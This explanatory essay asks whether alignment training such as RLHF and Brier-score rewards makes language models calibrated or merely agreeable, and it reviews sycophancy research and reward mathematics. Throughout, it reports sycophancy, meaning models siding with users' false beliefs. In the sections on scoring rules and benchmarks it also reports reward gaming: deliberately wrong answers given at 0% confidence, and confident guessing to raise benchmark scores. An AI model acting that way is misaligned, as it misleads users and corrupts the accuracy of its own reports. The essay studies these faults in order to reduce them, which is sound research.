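# Can alignment training make language models calibrated rather than merely agreeable?

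## What calibration, agreement and a lasting disposition mean

Alignment training adjusts a language model to respond in ways that people, or automated judges standing in for them, approve of. People often approve of true answers, since most people who ask a question want a correct one. But they can also approve of an answer that agrees with their mistaken view, or one that sounds more confident than the evidence warrants. Researchers therefore ask whether training can give a model a lasting tendency to match its confidence to the evidence or mostly teaches it to suit the person in the current conversation, since the two results can look identical in a short exchange.

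### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, which is the text it has been given. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, an open model with further training, answered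 in two sentences that gave the name and the dates of the presidency.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict good answers in a question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then moves the model towards the responses people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

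Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main form of preference tuning. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a given response to a prompt. In the optimisation step, the language model generates responses to a wide range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

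This procedure grades whole responses as better or worse, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce specific wording token by token. Lambert says this is why RLHF carries over to new domains far better. Its persistent weakness, he adds, is that the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Enough optimisation will produce responses that score well without being good, so developers add constraints that keep the model near its starting point. No step checks whether a response's confidence is justified unless the people comparing responses do so themselves, and a rater who does not know the answer has little to go on except how the response sounds.

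### Calibration and two ways to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it holds at 70% confidence are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this differs from being right. A model that answers correctly 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. Calibration is also a property of a set of answers, so a single reply can't show it.

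Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An evaluator groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages those differences, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both.

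Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 percentage points, the difference between its 90% confidence and its 70% accuracy. Each correct answer adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the total is 2.50 and the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.25. If the model had stated 70% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.21.

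| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven correct, 20% for the three wrong | 0.13 | 0.019 |

A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this weakness in general form. A model that put 90% on its correct answers and 20% on its wrong ones would be far more useful, yet its ECE would be worse and only its Brier score would improve. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers.

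If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated number affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so training on this score penalizes both overstated and understated confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. In the worked example, stating 90% instead of 70% raises the score by 0.2², or 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25.

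Knowing more does not necessarily make a model better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state probabilities and graded them with the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI had included calibration results in its GPT-4 report some years earlier.

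### Three places to read a model's confidence

Both scores require a confidence figure, which one can look for in a language model's token probabilities, its stated percentages or its verbal hedges. If a user asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the model might assign 96% probability to the token "yes". The same model might write that it is 80% sure if asked for a percentage, or, in ordinary conversation, that it believes so but the user may want to check. Token probabilities exist for every answer, but most users see only the text, where a percentage or hedge appears only if the model writes one.

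The three need not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the percentages it states are badly calibrated, or the reverse. Studies comparing the two have reached opposite conclusions about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes at least some of this disagreement to method, because the signal that looks better can change with how the evaluator measures the comparison, even when the answers are the same.

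A recurring claim in this field is that base models are well calibrated and post-training makes them less so. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes roughly this claim and attributes the harm to reward models that favour high confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a narrower finding, that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that RLHF hurts calibration there even where accuracy improves. This does not prove that post-training also harms the calibration of stated percentages or hedging. After post-training, a model's stated percentage is sometimes better calibrated than its raw probabilities, and a base model does not converse, so it offers no natural baseline for how an assistant ought to hedge.

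Hedges are the hardest of the three to score because words like "probably" don't specify a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* treats such expressions as a spread of probabilities and warns that users may still read more confidence into them than the model's accuracy supports. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) have two other language models read a reply and estimate what a person who spoke those words would pay for a bet that returns one dollar if the claim is true. The estimates correlated with human readers' consensus at 0.77, which is good enough to compare models but too rough to support strong conclusions about any single reply. Readers learn as little from a model that hedges every claim as from one that always sounds certain.

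### Sycophancy is not the opposite of calibration

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user when the evidence calls for correction, qualification or doubt. Many authors use the word more loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to siding with a user's factual error, flattery, emotional validation and selective framing. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours qualify. This matters to anyone choosing a model, because benchmarks that test different behaviours can rank the same model differently. Gemini is the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which assesses validation and framing in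 personal advice.

The word also suggests a motive, the wish for favour, which nobody has observed. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and propose the term "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure how people perceive the responses. Most researchers still use the old word, but to describe a pattern in a model's outputs rather than a motive.

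Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a usable test in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They count a response as sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less honest or rigorous, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or overstating certainty. Warmth alone does not qualify, nor does agreeing with a user who is right or changing an answer because the user has produced good evidence.

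Seen this way, sycophancy and poor calibration are separate faults, and a model can have either without the other. A model's 80% answers might be right 80% of the time when the question comes with no opinion attached, yet the model might switch to B when a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's B" without giving a reason. It would still score very well on tests that leave out users' opinions. A model that never shifts towards the user's view is not sycophantic in that sense, but if it states 99% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 29 points.

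At least one real model seems to be stubborn in this way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer, and varied the source of the assertion. On half of the questions, the model's answer had been wrong and the assertion pointed to the correct option. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much sounder. But when the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A good part of what a test would record as resistance to sycophancy in Opus 5 seems to be a general reluctance to revise its answers.

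Their standard judges a change of mind by the support available when the model answers, whatever the truth turns out to be. This is strict and, on reflection, correct, because credible evidence can point to the wrong option and a bare assertion can happen to be true. A model that abandons its answer because a user insists has given the insistence too much weight, even if the new answer is right. They also told models in some runs that only an independent grader would see the answer, and in others that the user would see it. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much in both cases. This counts against the usual view that models are seeking approval in the moment, though approval-based training may still have produced the habit.

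The two faults affect each other. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that if agreeing with a user changes a model's probabilities and not only its wording, training towards agreement should also affect its confidence scores. Confidence can also become inaccurate without pressure from the user. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neutral requests for elaboration to separate sycophancy from drift caused by the model's own earlier answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related finding that assistants are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it, which is the reverse of what sycophancy would predict.

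### What "lasting" can mean

A session is one conversation with its own context. Chatting does not ordinarily change a model's weights. If a user argues a model out of a correct answer on Monday, a new session on Tuesday starts with the same weights and an empty context. A company may later train on transcripts, but that produces a new version of the model. Many products also have memory, which saves notes or profiles about a user and adds them to the context of later sessions. This changes the model's context but not its weights.

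A disposition is a tendency, fixed in a model's weights, that appears across many contexts, including ones unlike its training. The weights stay the same from one session to the next, but this does not guarantee a disposition to be calibrated. Training might have produced only a narrow habit, such as stating sensible percentages on quiz questions, that never appears when a user asks for business advice. A tendency to agree with whoever is present also counts as a disposition. A model with this tendency will support a tax cut when talking to a user who favors it and oppose the same cut when talking to one who doesn't, so a single stable tendency produces inconsistent answers.

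So "lasting across sessions" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

- **Fresh conversations.** The same weights behave alike whenever a new session opens with an empty context. This is the easiest sense to test, and the interesting part is how varied the fresh sessions are.
- **Stored memory.** The behaviour holds when a memory system brings the user's views back into the context. A model could be well calibrated with strangers and bend towards a user whose politics, profession and pet theories sit in a saved profile.
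- **Further training.** The tendency survives when somebody trains the weights again, whether the developer preparing an update or a customer adapting the model to a task.

Some work has addressed the last of these directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models on inaccurate medical advice. One had previously gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as honesty, and the other had gone through no reinforcement learning at all. The first model declined somewhat less on health tests and far less on tests outside health. The protection might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding those traits, so Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

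### Three answers

Those who think alignment training mainly teaches agreement blame the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues that people comparing responses tend to favour those that match the premise of the question. The reward model learns a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and optimisation then strengthens it. On this account, optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, so agreement with false beliefs grows only if agreeing responses are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. If the model almost never changes its answers to suit the user's stance before preference tuning, there is little to amplify. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that would prevent this growth. A related argument about overconfidence does not depend on human raters. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong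 answer, so a model trained to do well on them gains by guessing.

Some more hopeful researchers accept much of this diagnosis but propose changing the reward. A developer can reward a model's stated probabilities using a proper scoring rule, or reward honesty and a willingness to admit uncertainty in realistic conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues took the second approach, mixing a small amount of such material into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. The model improved on most of the outside evaluations they ran, including tests of deception and sycophancy, in domains and under grading methods that the training had not used. They take this as a sign that training can reinforce durable traits. That inference is incomplete for calibration, because a grader who rewards a model for acknowledging uncertainty is rewarding how it speaks. Only a comparison with the facts shows whether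 the model expresses uncertainty about the answers that are actually doubtful.

Others hold that post-training gives a model a real character, but that its expression depends heavily on context. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training makes an honest assistant a likely character, but it is uncertain how reliably a given context elicits it. Lambert discusses a similar idea, that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains, and thinks it fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy kind that frontier models now receive. If Lambert is right, training has more room to build habits that the base model never had.

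Two recent results help explain why some people hold this intermediate view. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that training a model on situations close to a misbehaviour test reduced misbehaviour on that test but did not change the results of separate audits. The effects of training on documents about the company's principles for Claude, and on stories of AI systems acting well, did carry over to the audits, although this material resembled none of the tests. Botas and colleagues' Pander Score measures how far a model's expressed belief moves when the user's apparent belief moves; a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 on conversational prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. It scored 19 when the user assigned a task that took a doubtful claim for granted and an accurate view of the claim mattered. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored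 28 and 70 in the same two settings. All 18 models they tested deferred more when carrying out instructions than when discussing the claim.

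## What the mathematics of the reward predicts

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so one can calculate from the reward which habits training should strengthen before training begins. A reward learned from human preferences should strengthen agreement if agreeing responses score higher than correcting ones. If the reward is based on the model's stated confidence, the effect depends on the scoring rule, and some rules that look sensible reward wrong answers.

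### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

RLHF raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues study an idealised version of this step. For each prompt x, the procedure chooses the new model's probabilities π(y | x) for all possible responses y so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β stands for optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less a departure from the starting model costs. The problem has an exact solution:

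π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If every agreeing response earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 3 to 7, by e^(0.5β). That factor is 2.72 at β = 2 and 7.39 at β = 4. If correcting responses earn 0.5 more, training divides the odds by the same factor.

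| Rate of agreement with the false premise | Before training | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement earns 0.5 more | 30% | 54% | 76% |
| Correction earns 0.5 more | 30% | 14% | 5% |

The formula has no term for whether a response is true. Truth affects the outcome only through the scores.

Real responses do not fall into two groups with one score each, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. For any behaviour that one can measure in a response, the change in its average level equals the covariance, under the starting model, between the behaviour and the weight e^(βr), divided by Z. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this becomes

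change in rate = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where a is the starting rate, m₁ is the average weight of the responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the muscle example at β = 2, that is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, which takes the rate from 30% to 54%.

When the starting model almost never agrees with the false premise, the factor a(1 − a) is close to zero, so there is little agreement to amplify. A larger β can still make agreement common. With the same reward gap of 0.5, a starting rate of 1% rises to just 2.7% at β = 2 but to 60% at β = 10.

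Under light optimisation, the weights are nearly proportional to the rewards, and the condition simplifies to whether agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. If they do, agreement increases. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, and most of their later results concern its sign.

Under heavy optimisation, a developer who checks only average scores could wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall, because the exponential weights favour rare responses with very high scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in twenty scores 3 and the rest score 0. The average score is then 1 for agreement and 0.15 for correction. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1, as the averages suggest, but falls to 13% at β = 2, because the few high-scoring corrections now carry most of the weight.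 Likewise, a few very high-scoring flattering responses can make agreement rise even when corrections score higher on average.

Some developers use a reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The rate of a behaviour then changes by N times the behaviour's covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β. If agreeing responses always outscored corrections, a 30% rate of agreement would rise to 76% with four samples, because the system would return a correction only when all four were corrections.

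### From biased raters to a biased reward

The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example has to come from somewhere, and in RLHF it comes from people's comparisons. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equivalently, the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose y. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing response over a correction in 62% of comparisons. At β = 4, this mild preference is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

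Shapira and colleagues define rater bias using mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correction, because pairs of the same kind cannot show which kind raters favour. The bias is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over all mixed pairs. If Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, and there is enough data to learn them, this average equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing response and the correction.

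How often raters prefer agreement does not determine whether the reward favours it on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement over correction in 54% of pairs. But the fawning responses lose so heavily that the average log-odds for agreement are −0.09, so the resulting reward favours correction on average.

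People's preferences may also not fit any set of scores, for instance when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper gives an artificial case with four responses in which the bias measure is positive, at 0.32, but the learned reward favours correction by 0.07. It also proves a limit on how large a bias this kind of error can cancel. If all the preference probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's estimates of them are off by 2 percentage points on average, the error could cancel a bias of up to 0.22, but not one of 0.5.

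This bias favours whatever the user believes, not one side of an issue. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side therefore can't remove it, because the reward model would learn from both halves to score agreement highly.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the user's mistake, so the agreeing response looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture from this that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses than when somebody else does. They do not test the conjecture, but it is relevant to any company that trains on its users' own ratings. Researchers have directly measured how strongly real preference data lean towards agreement.

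### A penalty on agreement

If the reward overpays for agreement, the obvious remedy is to subtract something. Shapira and colleagues propose replacing the reward r with r − λ whenever a response agrees with a false premise, and they derive the size of the penalty:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the muscle example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns the rate of agreement to 30%. Of all models that agree with the false premise no more often than the starting model, the penalised model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of everything else the model learned from the reward.

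The guarantee is modest, because a model that endorsed the muscle myth 30% of the time before RLHF still does so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so the paper derives a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement down on average rather than on each prompt.

To apply the penalty, the developer needs to know which premises are false, because penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict users who are right. They also need an automated detector of agreement, which is difficult to build when a user's view is implicit or a response agrees through framing. A model optimised against the detector may produce agreeing responses that it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy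 under best-of-N sampling. The penalty also does not discourage a model from correcting the user with unwarranted certainty.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three open reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions with known answers. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them all with the reward models.

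The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, so size made little difference within this range. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Even if the reward favors agreement on only a minority of prompts, training can make a model much more agreeable on those prompts. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time on every prompt, and that agreement earns 0.5 more than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the other 65%. At β = 4, the rate of agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second. The overall rate is still 30%, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would conclude that training had changed nothing.

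Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of their gap and applied best-of-N sampling with a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement received a higher reward and fell on the others. This result follows partly from the method, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. However, the gap was measured on responses that one model was instructed to write, and it still predicted the direction of change for another model responding without those instructions. The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on a preference reward, and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison covers a single pair of models, so it is weaker evidence about training than the sampling results are about selection.

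The two sets of responses came from different instructions and may have differed in tone or length as well as in agreement. Reward models may score an encouraging style higher whether or not the response agrees with the user, and the experiment did not control for this. The 30–40% figure is therefore best read as the share of prompts on which agreement, together with the style that tends to come with it, scores higher. The share could be quite different for the larger, private reward models that companies use to train their products.

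### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Rewards based on a program's check of the answer do not depend on human approval, but they do not by themselves make a model's confidence accurate. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model earns 0.60 on average whether it states 60% confidence, 100% or none at all. Because stated confidence does not affect the reward, training gives the model no direct incentive to make it accurate.

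Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty equal to the squared error that the Brier score averages. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and its reward is

c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the earlier account of the Brier score. Subtracting this from q, the expected reward for correctness, leaves

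expected reward = q² − (p − q)²

The answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.16 less, or 0.20, if it states 100%.

| Stated confidence | Correctness only, 60% answer | With Brier term, 60% answer | With Brier term, 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
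| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating q, the probability that its answer is correct, as its confidence. The expected reward is then q², which increases with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both points. The second means that the model can't gain by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence, because its expected reward would be zero even though its stated confidence was accurate.

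A reward made of the Brier term alone would encourage deliberately wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, incurs no penalty, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average. The correctness reward has to outweigh this advantage, and a reward of 1 is just enough. If a developer halved it and left the Brier term unchanged, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score higher on average than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

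The same difficulty affects the choice of scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also proper. But the penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can outweigh it in every case. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The honest answer earns more only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit this in a toy guessing task, though not when they trained one on ordinary questions. A proper scoring rule ensures that honest confidence earns the best expected score for an answer already chosen, but the developer must check separately that the total reward still favours good answers.

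Many questions have more than one plausible answer, and a confidence figure for one answer doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to the others. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer minus the average squared error of the confidence figures. In one of the paper's medical examples, a model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. This list is much more useful than "tuberculosis, 40%" alone to a patient deciding whether to seek a further test.

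### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge their models by benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages confident falsehoods, because a wrong guess carries no extra penalty. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so its expected score is higher if it guesses than if it answers "I don't know". The paper also proves that under this kind of scoring, declining to answer never gives the best expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers being correct.

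"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Among the nine were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests models on software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

The effect shows up in real comparisons. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument by the same researchers, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini did so by answering almost everything, and it got more than three quarters wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four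 frontier models, withholding an answer when two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject it.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the same model should decline because answering would lose 0.6 on average. A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Asking the same questions at many thresholds shows much more, because a well-calibrated model will stop answering each question once t exceeds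 its chance of being right.

This argument about incentives better explains why a model would guess than why its guess would sound certain. Right-or-wrong marking penalises a model for declining to answer, but it need not penalise a hedge, because a program that reads only the chosen letter will give full marks to "probably C". The argument also assumes that developers adjust their data and methods to raise benchmark scores. That is plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

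Kalai and colleagues also argue that a calibrated base model will make errors. Training to predict text uses the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities, so a base model tends towards calibration over the text it might produce. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it should spread its probability over many dates, so when it has to write one, it will usually be wrong. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

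They conclude that a model that never makes such errors must be poorly calibrated. Calibration here refers to the probabilities of whole responses. An assistant that replies "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know someone's birthday no longer reproduces the distribution of its training text, so it has lost calibration in this sense, but its confidence in its claims may still match the evidence. Poorer calibration of this kind after post-training is therefore not always a fault.

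### What the theorems leave open

All these results describe the best possible behaviour on the prompts used in training. The preference theorems assume that training can adjust the responses to one prompt without affecting the responses to any other. A real model uses the same weights for every response, and what it learns from one prompt may or may not carry over to others. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model's calibration error often remained high on unfamiliar kinds of question.

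The Brier reward also cannot correct a tendency that never appears in training. If users never state an opinion in the training questions, a model that would defer to them gets the same reward as one that would give their unsupported assertions little weight.

Adding users' opinions to the training questions would help, but the effect depends on how often those opinions are right, because the true chance q is a frequency over the training data. If the suggestions in that data are right 80% of the time, a model that maximises its reward should learn to rely on suggestions. With users who are mostly wrong, the same reliance would produce sycophancy, even though the model was well calibrated on its training data.

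Scoring rules also require an answer key. A model trained this way learns the probability that the marking system will accept its answer, so errors in the key become errors in its confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly because mistakes by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Many questions have no key, such as whether a user should leave a job or how good their short story is, and a business forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known. The agreement penalty has the same limitation, since someone must first establish that the user's premise is false. For most personal advice and creative feedback, developers have only the judgments of people or other models to train on.

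## What human preference data and automated judges reward

The experiment by Shapira and colleagues does not show why open reward models sometimes score agreement above correction. The people who compare responses are the obvious possible source, but the pattern could also come from the written instructions that developers give to automated judges, or from the models that write the responses.

### The Perez graph

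People who say that RLHF causes sycophancy often cite a graph from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. In their test, a user gives a short biography with an opinion in it, then asks the model to choose between two answers. For example, Alice, a language researcher from California who thinks her field has made remarkable progress, asks whether the model agrees that most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track. A model that ignored the biographies would side with the user about half the time.

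The graph plots agreement against model size for models with different amounts of RLHF, including none. Agreement rises steeply with size but shows no clear trend with RLHF, and at one size it falls slightly as RLHF continues. Perez and colleagues concluded only that RLHF does not remove the tendency to agree and may encourage models to keep it.

They also suggested that the habit might come from the text models learn from. People with similar views often talk to each other on discussion sites, so a text that opens with an opinion tends to continue with similar ones. A larger model learns such patterns better. If this is right, agreement begins as a reasonable prediction about text, and a base model will show it without having been rewarded for it.

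In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base models sided with the user about 53–57% of the time, and the rate did not rise with size. Two of OpenAI's instruction-trained models did so more than 90% of the time, and only one of them had been trained with reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues at Google also found in 2023 that supervised instruction tuning made the company's PaLM models more sycophantic, though the large base models were already sycophantic.

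Readers of the replication suggested several reasons why it conflicted with Anthropic's result, including a different way of scoring the answers and a slightly different prompt. When nostalgebraist tested these two explanations, neither change made much difference. The graph is therefore poor evidence that RLHF creates sycophancy, though the replication provides fair evidence that some other form of post-training can.

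### What Anthropic's raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the preference data directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and discussed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

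All five models had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers examined HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

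Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. An authoritative tone also ranked near the top, which matters for calibration because it favours responses that sound sure. Truthful responses were also more likely to win, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Users' beliefs are often true, and the regression can't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with mistakes because both get the same label.

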